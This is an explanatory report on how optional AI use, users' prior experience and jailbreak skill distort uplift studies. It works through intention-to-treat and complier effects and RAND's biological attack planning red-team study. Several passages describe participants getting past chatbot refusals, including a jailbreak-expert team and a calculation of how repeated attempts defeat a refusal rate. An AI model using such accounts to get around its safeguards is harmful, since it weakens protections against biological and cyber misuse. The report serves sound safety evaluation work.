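# How optional AI use, prior experience with language models and jailbreak skill distort measurements of AI-assisted performance

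## What an uplift study compares and how participants can distort it

An uplift study measures uplift, the change in people's performance caused by access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, relative to a stated alternative such as internet search. It is an experiment, usually randomised, in which researchers give one group a task and an AI assistant, give another group the same task without the assistant, and compare the results. The assistants are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have run uplift studies on education, office work and programming. AI companies and governments also use them to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

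*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such experiments, avoids "uplift" as a label because the word presupposes improvement, while access to a model may change nothing or make people worse at the task. In this report, uplift can be zero or negative.

### Why test people at all

Testing the model alone is much cheaper. Evaluators give it a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and record its score. By early 2025 such scores were already alarming in biology. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recalls that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. It was still unclear whether a novice could use the model's knowledge to do laboratory work. Yet decisions based on these evaluations often concern novices. Anthropic's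 *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sets the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk at significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree.

People using a model can score far lower than the model does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full scenarios, three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The transcripts partly explain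 the model users' low scores. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and when a model did name the right condition, people did not always include it in their answer.

Uplift can also be large while models still outperform the people using them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with mid-2025 models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices without them, and that the models alone often beat the novices using them. The tasks and models in the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but high standalone scores went with no benefit in one and a fourfold gain in the other, so nobody could have predicted the uplift from the model's score alone. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a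 model's best help, and participants in both studies elicited less than the models could give.

### The usual design

The Active Site trial, named after the organisation that ran it, is close to the standard form. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to a treatment arm, which could use the internet and the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a control arm, which had the internet alone. Over eight weeks both arms attempted the same five laboratory tasks, such as keeping a culture of human cells alive through three rounds of transfer. Staff scored the samples against numerical thresholds without knowing which arm each came from.

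Each part of this design varies between studies. Researchers recruit novices to test whether a model lets untrained people do skilled work, and experts to test whether it makes specialists faster or better. Random assignment is common but not universal. For example, Zhang and colleagues had ten of their participants alternate between working with and without models from one task to the next.

Measured uplift depends on what the control arm can use. Uplift over a library differs from uplift over a search engine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, cites a control condition of "2023 level online resources", which is meant to keep AI out of the comparison, and notes that search engines and websites now contain much AI output. Participants in the control arm can also open a commercial chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial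 generally cannot get the drug themselves. Use of the assistant by the control arm is called contamination, and it makes the measured uplift too small if the assistant helps. Hong and colleagues blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search results, on the devices they handed out.

Many studies score the task by counting how many people finish it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for taking several measurements along the way and recording how participants used the model. That record is important because people with access to a model can use it in very different ways.

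### Three participants who change the result

A participant in the treatment arm might watch videos and never open the chatbot she was given. Her score would still count toward the average for people with AI, though AI contributed nothing to it. Some participants in the Active Site trial came close to this. Total use per participant over eight weeks ranged from near zero to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate.

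Another participant has never used a chatbot. He types three keywords, as he would into a search engine, gets a general answer and moves on without asking a follow-up question. He lacks familiarity, meaning experience and skill with language models before the study, which some researchers call AI literacy. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner from an AI company said that a complete beginner would probably show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning.

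A third participant asks a question about a pathogen, and the model declines to answer. She concludes that it is useless for this task and stops asking. Someone else might know a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer a request it is meant to refuse, and get the information. The final scores don't show whether she gave up after a refusal or the model lacked the information.

When participants ignore the AI, have little experience with language models or can't jailbreak them, the treatment arm's results usually look more like the control arm's. The study then understates how much a helpful model would help a practised and persistent user. The bias can also run the other way. If an assistant misleads people, participants who ignore it do better than they would have by using it. A sample of heavy chatbot users will also show more uplift than the general public would get.

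### What random assignment guarantees

In random assignment, chance alone decides who gets the assistant, so participants' existing traits, such as education, motivation, practice with chatbots and knowledge of jailbreaks, can differ between the arms only by chance. This holds even for traits that nobody measured, which is why researchers trust the method so much.

Random assignment does not guarantee that the arms of a particular trial are equal. With ten people in each arm, most of the experienced users could easily end up in one of them. Larger trials make such an imbalance less likely, and a correctly calculated confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, already accounts for chance imbalances. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring participants' familiarity with AI before assignment and, in trials of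 fewer than 500 people, randomising within groups of similar experience. Random assignment also does not make the sample resemble the people the study is meant to be about, since a study that recruits only students will have only students in both arms.

Randomisation cannot balance assistant use or refusals between the arms, because both occur after assignment and only in the arm that has the assistant.

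Letting participants choose how much to use the model does not bias the result as long as researchers compare everyone in one arm with everyone in the other. That comparison measures the effect of giving people like these access to the model, including the fact that some will ignore it or give up on it. Bias can enter when researchers try to measure the effect on people who actually use the model by comparing heavy users with light users, or by dropping participants who never opened the chatbot. Participants chose how much to use the model, so these groups may differ in other ways. Keen users may be more able than the rest, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. It is equally plausible that struggling participants used the chatbot most, which would hide the benefit.

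### Confounder or effect modifier

A confounder, in the strict sense, influences both who gets or uses the assistant and how well they perform, so it makes the estimate of the assistant's effect wrong. An effect modifier is a characteristic that makes the assistant help some people more than others. The estimate is still right for the people in the study, but it poorly predicts the effect on anyone else. People who write about uplift often call both "confounders", although the two need different remedies.

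Familiarity with language models is an effect modifier when researchers compare randomly assigned arms, because chance decided who had access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists it and subject expertise as the moderators (its term for effect modifiers) most likely to change the size of the effect. Familiarity becomes a confounder when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. In a survey that compares office workers who have taken up AI with those who have not, experience with chatbots affects both that choice and the quality of the work. The same confounding occurs within a randomised trial when researchers compare heavy users with light users.

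Jailbreak skill also modifies the effect of AI access when participants are randomly assigned to arms, but only where the model would otherwise refuse. It becomes a confounder if researchers compare participants who got answers with those the model refused, because people who know how to get around refusals probably know more about language models in general.

Optional use is not a confounder in either comparison. Opening the chatbot is a step between being offered the assistant and performing the task, and is in effect taking the treatment. The factors behind that choice, such as motivation, ability or familiarity, confound a comparison of users with non-users.

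Paskov and colleagues use the term a little more loosely when they warn that familiarity may act as a confounder if it is unevenly spread between the arms. In a properly randomised trial, a statistician would call that chance imbalance, though it distorts that trial's result in much the same way. If the researchers did not assign people at random, it is confounding in the strict sense. Uneven dropout can bring a similar bias back into a randomised trial, for example if inexperienced people leave the treatment arm in frustration.

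### Refusals, classifiers and helpful-only models

Whether participants need a jailbreak depends on which version of a model the researchers provide. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and may also add a safety classifier, a separate filter that blocks certain requests or answers regardless of how the model would respond. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards on the company's Astra model, lists refusals and classifiers as distinct layers. For internal testing, developers also keep a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training.

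Removing a model's safety classifiers can leave its refusal training in place, and vice versa. The models in the Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers, but that alone does not undo refusal training. A classifier placed in front of a helpful-only model would still block answers, and a jailbreak that works on the model may still trigger the classifier. Anthropic also found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks.

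Uplift studies of the same underlying model could reach different results depending on which version they use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, but Fable 5.1, which Anthropic releases to the public, has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology. Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell well short of running an autonomous influence campaign, while the fully trained version refused the tasks. A tester with only the fully trained version would have learned very little about the model's ability.

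Refusal rates also vary by model and account, and they can change during a study. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so a participant's jailbreaks might work on one model but fail on its successor. OpenAI also applies broader refusals to accounts it assesses as higher risk, so two people in the same treatment arm could type the same question and receive different responses. A researcher working on a cybersecurity experiment told Paskov and colleagues that what was nominally the same model had begun to refuse far more often.

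### Three kinds of validity

Methodologists sort problems like these by the type of validity they threaten. Construct validity is how closely what a study provides and measures matches what the researchers mean to study. Internal validity is how well the study supports the claim that access to the model caused the difference between the arms. External validity is how well the result carries over to other people, settings and models.

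Whether an event undermines a study's result depends on what the researchers claim to have measured. If a safety classifier blocks half the questions in a treatment arm, the result can still show the effect of a consumer product, but it has a construct validity problem if it is reported as the most the underlying model could do for a determined attacker. The same problem arises when participants in the treatment arm largely ignore the chatbot, and dropping the people who ignored it to fix this puts internal validity at risk. Participants' familiarity with chatbots mainly threatens external validity. A trial of people who had barely used a chatbot in 2025 can have no internal flaws and still understate what practised users could have done with the same model that year.

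## How much each factor can change the measured effect

Three people could read the same trial of a chatbot and need different numbers from it. A head teacher deciding whether to pay for licences wants to know the effect of offering the chatbot to pupils, many of whom will ignore it. A pupil who intends to use it wants to know how much it helps those who do. A biosecurity official wants to know how much it could help a skilled, determined person who knows how to get good answers from a language model and can get past any refusal.

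The head teacher needs the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone in one arm with everyone in the other. The pupil wants something closest to the complier effect, which is the average effect on people who use the assistant when researchers offer it and not otherwise. The official needs what could be called the skilled-user effect, which can't be calculated from an ordinary trial. To measure it, researchers would have to recruit skilled people or train participants, and give them a model that will answer their questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that a test of maximal performance may require models without safeguards, or help with jailbreaking.

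One person who runs these trials complained to Paskov and colleagues that studies often measure how well people use AI now, when the safety question is how well they would use it after a few more years of practice. Hong and colleagues warn that their own laboratory results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

The same fact about a trial can distort one of these numbers and belong in another:

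| | Effect of offering the model | Effect on people who use it | Effect on a skilled user whom no refusal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people never open the assistant | Part of the answer | Distortion | Distortion |
| Many have little experience with language models | Part of the answer, if the intended users are equally inexperienced | Part of the answer, on the same condition | Distortion |
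| The model refuses some requests | Part of the answer, if the public version refuses them too | Part of the answer, on the same condition | Distortion |

A head teacher measuring the effect of buying a chatbot for a school should count pupils who never open it, because the school is paying for their access too. An official measuring how much the chatbot could help a determined attacker has to exclude people who never open it, because such an attacker would use it.

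### When some people ignore the assistant

Suppose 60% of the treatment arm use the assistant. These participants are somewhat more capable than the rest. Without help, they would succeed 35% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the others. Using the assistant adds 20 percentage points to their success rate.

| | Share of each arm | Success in the control arm | Success in the treatment arm |
|---|---|---|---|
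| People who use the assistant if offered it | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| People who ignore it | 40% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Whole arm | 100% | 30% | 42% |

The intention-to-treat effect is 42 − 30 = 12 points. This is the right figure for the head teacher, but it understates a user's gain by 8 points.

Comparing users with non-users inside the treatment arm overstates the effect of using the assistant. The difference is 55 − 22.5 = 32.5 points, but 12.5 of those points come from a difference in ability that existed before the trial began. A per-protocol analysis, which keeps only participants who followed the study's rules, overstates the effect by less. If the rules told the treatment arm to use the assistant, this analysis compares the users' 55% with the control arm's 30% and gives 25 points. That is still too high because the analysis excludes the weaker participants who ignored the assistant from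 the treatment arm but keeps their counterparts in the control arm.

Now suppose that struggling participants are the ones who use the AI. Without it, users would succeed 25% of the time and non-users 37.5%. The control arm still succeeds 30% of the time and the treatment arm 42%, but comparing users with non-users now gives 45 − 37.5 = 7.5 points, compared with 32.5 in the first version, even though the benefit of use is 20 points in both.

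The complier effect avoids this error. Researchers can't see who in the control arm would have used the assistant, but random assignment makes the share of such people the same in both arms, apart from chance. Sort the participants, in thought, by what they would do:

- Compliers use the assistant if researchers offer it and not otherwise.
- Never-users ignore it in either arm.
- Always-users get hold of a chatbot in either arm.

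Never-users work without the assistant in both arms and always-users work with it in both, so neither group's performance differs between arms. The whole difference must therefore come from the compliers. If Y1 and Y0 are mean success in the treatment and control arms, c is the compliers' share of participants and E is the average effect on them, then Y1 − Y0 = c × E.

Researchers can find c from the share of people using an assistant in each arm, p1 and p0. Users in the treatment arm are compliers and always-users, while users in the control arm are always-users alone, so p1 − p0 = c. Dividing gives

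**E = (Y1 − Y0) / (p1 − p0)**

In the example this is 12 / 0.6 = 20 points, regardless of which kind of person chose to use the assistant. The formula also works when some people in the control arm use a chatbot. If a fifth of the participants would find one even in the control arm, and gain the same 20 points from it, control success rises to 34% and the intention-to-treat effect falls to 8 points. The formula still gives 8 / (0.6 − 0.2) = 20 points, but this estimate now applies only to the 40% of people whose behaviour the offer changed.

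### What the formula assumes

According to *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026), researchers can estimate the intention-to-treat effect under essentially no assumptions if nobody drops out and no data are missing. Estimating the complier effect requires more assumptions.

The formula is valid only if the offer affects performance solely through use of the assistant. This condition fails if the treatment arm also gets training or a better interface. It also fails if people in the control arm become discouraged because they know what they are missing, or work harder to prove they don't need it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists both reactions as threats. Suppose discouragement lowers the control arm's score by 3 points. The difference between the arms rises from 12 to 15 points,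 and the formula gives 25 instead of 20. The division enlarges every such error, and enlarges it more when take-up is low. If the offer raised use by only 10 percentage points, the same 3-point drop would add 30 points to the estimate.

The definition of "use" must also include everyone who benefited from the assistant. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests that researchers set a working definition of compliance, for example using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. That definition is sensible for monitoring a trial but risky as the formula's denominator. If only half the users in the example pass the threshold, the formula becomes 12 / 0.3 = 40, because it credits all the users' gains to half of them. Counting anyone who ever opened the chatbot avoids that mistake, but the result is an average over people who tried it once and people who relied on it daily.

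The estimate assumes that participants don't affect one another. If an employee passes AI-written templates to colleagues in the control arm, Y0 rises but p0 doesn't, so the estimate is too low. Dropout can undo the random assignment by leaving the three types of participant in different proportions in the two arms. The derivation also excludes people who would use a chatbot only if researchers denied them one, but they are probably rare.

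Even when all of this holds, the complier effect doesn't measure the effect on never-users, who may have ignored the assistant because it couldn't help them much. It also reflects how people actually used the assistant, sometimes with little effort or skill, so it can be well below the skilled-user effect.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and the complier effect as a check. It also recommends choosing between such quantities before collecting data. A researcher who chooses afterwards can pick the larger number.

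### Take-up among programmers

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-documented workplace example of this correction. It analyses randomised trials with a total of 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The AI assistant was the 2022–23 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as the developer typed and could do far less than the coding agents of 2026. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are pieces of work submitted for review.

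In September 2022 Microsoft emailed a randomly chosen half of 1,746 developers an invitation to use Copilot. Two weeks later 8.5% of them had signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5% within two weeks. In April the company opened Copilot to the control group, whose members had begun asking for it, so the two groups' use of Copilot differed substantially for only a couple of months. Accenture added training and asked managers to encourage people to use the tool, and take-up there levelled off at a little over 60%. Across the three companies, 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot, even though it ran inside software they already used.

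Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers in the treatment arm completed an estimated 3.9% more pull requests than those in the control arm, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 3.8. Cui and colleagues then used assignment as an instrument for adoption, which amounts to the division in the formula above, and estimated an effect of 22.2% on adopters, with a standard error of 22.0. The ratio of the two estimates implies that assignment raised use by only about 18 percentage points on average over those weeks. Dividing by 0.18 multiplied both the effect and its standard error by nearly six. Neither estimate differs reliably from zero, so a reader who sees only "22%" could think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

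The headline estimate is a 26% increase in completed pull requests among adopters, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. It pools the three companies and gives most weight to the weeks when the treatment and control groups differed most in their use of Copilot. The 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%. This is fairly good evidence that this version of Copilot helped the people who took it up, but the interval is too wide to estimate the size of the benefit well.

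Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect without relying on random assignment, by comparing changes among developers who adopted it with changes among those who had not. This gave 7.6% at Microsoft, against 27.4% from the weighted experimental analysis, and 52.7% at Accenture, against 17.9%. Self-selection may therefore have lowered the estimate at Microsoft and raised it at Accenture, although both companies used the same product. Chance could explain some of the gap, especially at Accenture, where the experimental estimate has a standard error of 18.7. The two methods also average over different people. Even so, researchers could not safely correct such a comparison by assuming that keen users are more able.

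It is also unclear who the compliers were. Cui and colleagues suggest they might be junior developers who still read all their email and stand to gain most from Copilot, which would make the complier effect larger than the effect on developers in general. They might equally be people who write little code and have time to read company announcements, which would make it smaller.

A manager who plans to offer Copilot without requiring it would want the intention-to-treat effect. But that effect depends on how many people adopt the tool, so an estimate can become outdated within a year even if the model doesn't change. By January 2024, 75.6% of Microsoft's original treatment arm had adopted Copilot. Cui and colleagues therefore caution managers against forecasting from the early adoption rates and suggest that the effect on adopters may be the better guide.

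Low take-up is common when employers hand out AI tools. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes an experiment in which 56 large firms distributed licences for Microsoft's office assistant at random among more than 6,000 workers. In an average week, 38% of the workers with a licence used it. The researchers could observe use of only that product, so they couldn't tell how many people in either arm were using another chatbot. That information is necessary to apply the formula to AI in general.

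Some much larger datasets lack random assignment. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's weeks with one another, which removes lasting differences in skill and role. They also held coding time constant, because engineers may use Copilot more in busy weeks. They estimate that engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest use than in weeks without it. This method is much better than comparing keen engineers with reluctant ones, but it can't rule out that some weeks bring work that both suits Copilot and splits into many pull requests.

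### Take-up among pupils

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. Randomly chosen year groups spent their compulsory remedial maths sessions practising on the learning site Khan Academy. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available throughout, so access was not an obstacle to using it. The other year groups kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included maths software without a chatbot.

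In the second year, 96% of pupils sent the tutor at least one message, but few used it much. The median pupil sent no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and messaged the tutor in 17% of the exercise sessions that contained a mistake. Most messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. After Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, the share of sessions with a message did not detectably change.

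It is hard to say what take-up was in this trial. If it means ever having used the tutor, it was 96%, and the complier formula would hardly change the result. Using the 17% figure instead would multiply the result by nearly six. Neither calculation would isolate the tutor's effect, because assignment also changed the pupils' practice exercises. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes the general point that assignment to a conversation with an AI often bundles several components.

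Oreopoulos and Low show that dividing the effect of assignment by the amount of AI use can overstate the AI's effect. Assignment to Khan Academy with an AI tutor raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread) over a school year. Dividing that gain by the number of conversations would give an effect of 0.04 standard deviations for each weekly chat, which they find hard to believe of a single conversation. They think practice explains most of the gain, and earlier estimates for Khan Academy without the tutor imply similar gains per hour. Among pupils who had the program, those who chatted more scored slightly higher, but this association disappeared once Oreopoulos and Low controlled for how many skills each pupil had mastered.

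They also report a larger effect, 0.14 standard deviations, for a full year of active participation in the second year. They calculated it by dividing that year's effect of 0.084 by the share of time, about 0.6, that pupils in the treated year groups were actually in the remedial program. This corrects for pupils leaving the sessions but not for pupils ignoring the tutor. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, uses 0.14 as his main figure, which is defensible if the question is about pupils who attend all year. The smaller figures are a better starting point for a school district deciding whether to buy the program. None of these figures measures the effect of using an AI tutor.

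The trial also illustrates the risk of per-protocol analysis. Pupils left the remedial sessions once their scores were high enough, so an analysis of those who remained would exclude the pupils who had improved most, and would exclude more of them if the program worked. When Oreopoulos and Low tried this restriction, the remaining treated pupils had started 0.088 standard deviations behind the remaining control pupils, compared with a gap of 0.044 in the full sample. The estimated effect barely changed in this case, but they still kept the pupils who left in the main analysis because dropping them gives up the randomised comparison.

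None of these numbers is close to an estimate of the skilled-user effect. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news organisation, that the tutor is ready for a keen pupil who wants to use it well, but that most pupils don't use it that way. Pupils in this trial made too little serious use of the tutor to show whether a trial of keen pupils would have found a much larger benefit.

### Experience with language models

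Familiarity can change a result in two ways. The first, which has a much smaller effect, is chance imbalance in the random assignment. If half the population has experience with language models, a treatment arm of 12 people should contain six experienced ones, but it will often contain four or eight. The standard error of the experienced share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 12), or about 14 percentage points. If experience adds 15 points to a person's chance of success, but only when the assistant is available, this imbalance produces a standard error of about 2.2 points in the measured uplift. With 75 people per arm, it is 0.9 points. The mix in the control arm makes no difference because experience doesn't help people without the assistant.

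These errors are small compared with the other noise in such trials. If 30% of the control arm and 42% of the treatment arm succeed, the standard error of the difference is about 19 points with 12 people per arm and about 8 points with 75. Both figures already include the error from chance differences in experience between the arms. The possibility that the arms differed in chatbot experience is therefore usually a poor reason to dismiss a trial of 150 people, unless experience matters far more than in this example.

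In the Microsoft trial, junior developers made up 61% of the treatment arm and 55% of the control arm, an imbalance that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Cui and colleagues estimate that adopting Copilot raised pull requests by 40% among junior developers and 7% among senior ones. If those estimates are accurate, the extra junior developers in the treatment arm would raise the measured effect on adopters by about 2 percentage points, much less than the estimate's standard error of 13 points.

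Effect modification is the larger problem, and adding participants doesn't fix it. Suppose experienced users gain 25 points from a model and everyone else gains 5. If 30% of a trial's participants are experienced, the average uplift will be 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 5 = 11 points. If 80% are experienced, it will be 21 points with the same model. A reader who didn't know how many participants in each trial were experienced could easily conclude that the second trial tested a better model.

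If researchers report the effect for each group, readers can work out the average for any other mix. A population that is 60% experienced would gain 17 points. The difficulty is measuring the group effects well enough, since *Principles and Guidelines* puts the sample needed to test a difference between groups at about four times that for the overall effect. In the Microsoft trial, adopters who had been at the company for less than the median time gained an estimated 39% in pull requests, and the others 13%. With well over a thousand developers, a gap that size could still easily have been chance. (Time at the company is also no measure of experience with AI, so this says more about precision than about familiarity.)

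Differences in take-up can also look like differences in benefit. If everyone who uses an assistant gains 20 points, but 80% of experienced people and only 40% of beginners use it, the intention-to-treat effects are 16 and 8 points. Experience then appears to double the benefit, although it has only doubled take-up. Cui and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own data, in which newer employees were more likely to adopt Copilot and to keep using it.

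People also gain experience during a trial. Cui and colleagues compared adopters with non-adopters and found that adoption was associated with 2% more pull requests in the first three months and 11% more later, which looks like learning. The estimates based on random assignment were 32% for both periods, with standard errors of around 20 percentage points. We can't tell from these data whether the developers got better at using Copilot.

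### Refusals

In a simple model of refusals, r is the share of the requests a participant needs to make that the model refuses, and j is the chance that the participant gets an answer anyway. The model answers a share 1 − r at once, and the participant recovers a further share r × j. If the benefit is proportional to the share of needed requests that end in an answer, then

**observed effect = full effect × [1 − r(1 − j)]**

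If the full effect is 20 points and the model refuses half the requests a participant needs, a participant who can get past 20% of refusals (j = 0.2) gains 20 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 12 points. A participant with j = 0.9 gains 19, so the difference in jailbreak skill changes the observed effect by 7 points. If the model refused only a tenth of needed requests, the two participants would gain 18.4 and 19.8 points, a difference of only 1.4.

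Repeated attempts can partly make up for a lack of jailbreak skill. In the OpenAI tests where Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, 8.5% got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse a similar one, and a company may restrict the account. But the calculation suggests that j depends heavily on whether participants keep trying, and a paid volunteer has less reason to keep trying than an attacker.

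The formula leaves out the time participants lose to refusals and the possibility that some give up. A participant who spends an hour getting an answer has an hour less for the task, which lowers the observed effect even when j is high. If a quarter of participants stop using the model after an early refusal and gain nothing from it, the 12-point effect falls to 9 points.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the effect shrinks in proportion to the number of answers a participant fails to get. Suppose a task requires five separate answers, and a participant who lacks any one of them gains nothing. If the model refuses half of the requests (r = 0.5) and the participant gets past 20% of refusals (j = 0.2), the chance of getting each answer is 0.6 and the chance of getting all five is about 8%, so the observed effect falls from 20 points to 1.6. With j = 0.9 it is still 15.5, almost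 ten times as large. The assumption can just as easily overstate the loss, because refusals have little effect on performance if the refused answers are easy to find with a search engine.

### When the factors combine

The optional-use and refusal examples both have a full effect of 20 points and an observed effect of 12, so the final scores of the two trials would look the same. In the optional-use example, 40% of the treatment arm didn't use the model, which would have answered everything. In the refusal example, everyone used the model, but it refused to answer 40% of what they needed. The complier formula divides the observed effect by the share of the treatment arm that used the model. This gives 20 points for the optional-use trial but leaves the refusal trial at 12, because that share is 100%.

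If only 60% of participants use the model and refusals independently reduce its benefit to 60% of the full effect, a 20-point effect is measured as 20 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.2 points. Correcting for take-up raises the estimate to 12. The full effect of 20 may itself be an average. For example, three-quarters of the sample might be experienced users who gain 25 points, while the rest gain 5. An experienced user whom the model never refused would then gain 25 points, although the trial's intention-to-treat effect is 7.2.

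The three factors are probably not independent. People who know language models well are probably more willing to use one and better at getting past refusals, so some participants may benefit from all three factors while others gain almost nothing. Researchers can separate the causes only if they logged who used the assistant, how experienced each person was and which requests the model refused.

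## Jailbreak experts in RAND's biological attack planning study

In 2023 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, tested whether chatbots made people better at planning a biological attack. Some teams struggled to get answers from the models, so the researchers added a team skilled in jailbreaking, which got the highest score in the study. After reading that team's chat logs, the researchers rejected the explanation that jailbreaks gave it knowledge the other teams couldn't reach, but the study's design can neither confirm that explanation nor rule it out.

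### Twelve teams, four scenarios and two models

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest describe a red-team exercise, in which people play attackers. They formed 12 teams of three researchers, called red cells, and wrote four scenarios that set out the attackers' aims and resources. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Both models dated from summer 2023. Mouton and colleagues don't name them because they didn't want single examples to mislead readers about any one product.

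RAND randomly assigned each cell a scenario and a kind of access. Each cell then had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work at most 80 hours on it.

RAND suggested that each red cell include a strategist, at least one person with biology experience and one with experience of language models. Every cell also received a two-page introduction to the assistant that covered writing prompts and gave some guidance on jailbreaking. Although two pages is not much training, these participants were better prepared than most of the public.

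Eight experts scored the plans for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology and four judged the operational side. They scored the plans individually, then met for two days to debate their differences before submitting final scores. The main outcome, viability, is the geometric mean of the two scores, √(biology × operations), so a lopsided plan rates lower than a balanced one with the same total. A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one that scores 3 on both gets 3.

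### The main result

Red cells with a model scored 3.30 on average, 0.22 points lower than the 3.52 average for red cells with only the internet. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No plan in the study scored 7 or higher, the range RAND labelled satisfactory.

Although 36 people worked in the red cells, the comparison uses only 12 scores, eight with a model and four without. The published scores imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues write that they could have detected a change of about 1 point with their sample, and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would have required a sample ten times as large. One point is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant, so the study would have missed a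 true effect of that size about half the time.

A single cell could also change the result substantially. The internet-only cell in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and got the lowest score of the four internet-only cells. Without that scenario, the cells with a model would have scored 0.57 points lower than the others instead of 0.22.

### What the teams said about refusals

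LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the cells with access to it told RAND that they went back to ordinary search as a result. One said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". Another found the model "really hard to jailbreak". That cell got a decent amount of information from the model but still checked the answers with a search engine. A third got some information when a jailbreak worked but had more success on the internet.

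All of these cells opened the assistant, so they would have counted as users in the complier formula, even though some worked much like internet-only cells for part of the project.

LLM B answered more readily. One cell reported that it could "easily get around its safeguards", and another said the model would answer eventually, sometimes after four or five attempts. The cells complained mostly about time and accuracy. The model gave useful answers in small pieces, and the cells had to check them. The most satisfied cell, in the first scenario, said it had been getting the information it needed from LLM B, but its plan received the lowest score of the 12 red cells.

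The cells with LLM B averaged 2.96, compared with 3.64 for the cells with LLM A. The opposite would be expected if refusals were the main thing that limited the teams' performance. This is weak evidence, because there were only four cells for each model and the models differed in more than how often they refused. But it is consistent with the possibility that the models' answers were of little use to the teams, in which case getting past more refusals would have helped very little.

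The separate scores for biology and operations are weak evidence in the other direction. Cells with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than internet-only cells on operations (p = 0.14) and 0.50 points lower on biology (p = 0.68). Those cells had complained most about refusals on biology, so the model may have helped on the questions it answered. The pattern could also be due to chance, and the chat logs didn't show conclusively that the model's answers led to the higher operations scores.

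### The crimson and black cells

RAND ran three more cells, all on the third scenario and with a model. Two "crimson cells" had operational experience but little experience with biology or language models. The "black cell," the team of jailbreak experts, knew language models very well but had no biology or operational background.

| Viability score in the third scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
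|---|---|---|---|
| Red cells (mixed experience) | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Crimson cells (little model or biology experience) | no such cell | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black cell (skilled in jailbreaking) | no such cell | no such cell | 5.24 |

The crimson cells ranked last and third from last among all 15. RAND printed a viability score of 1.25 for the second crimson cell, but its separate scores for biology and operations imply about 1.94. It ranks last with either figure. Mouton and colleagues suggest that a lack of prior knowledge may have held these teams back even with a model's help.

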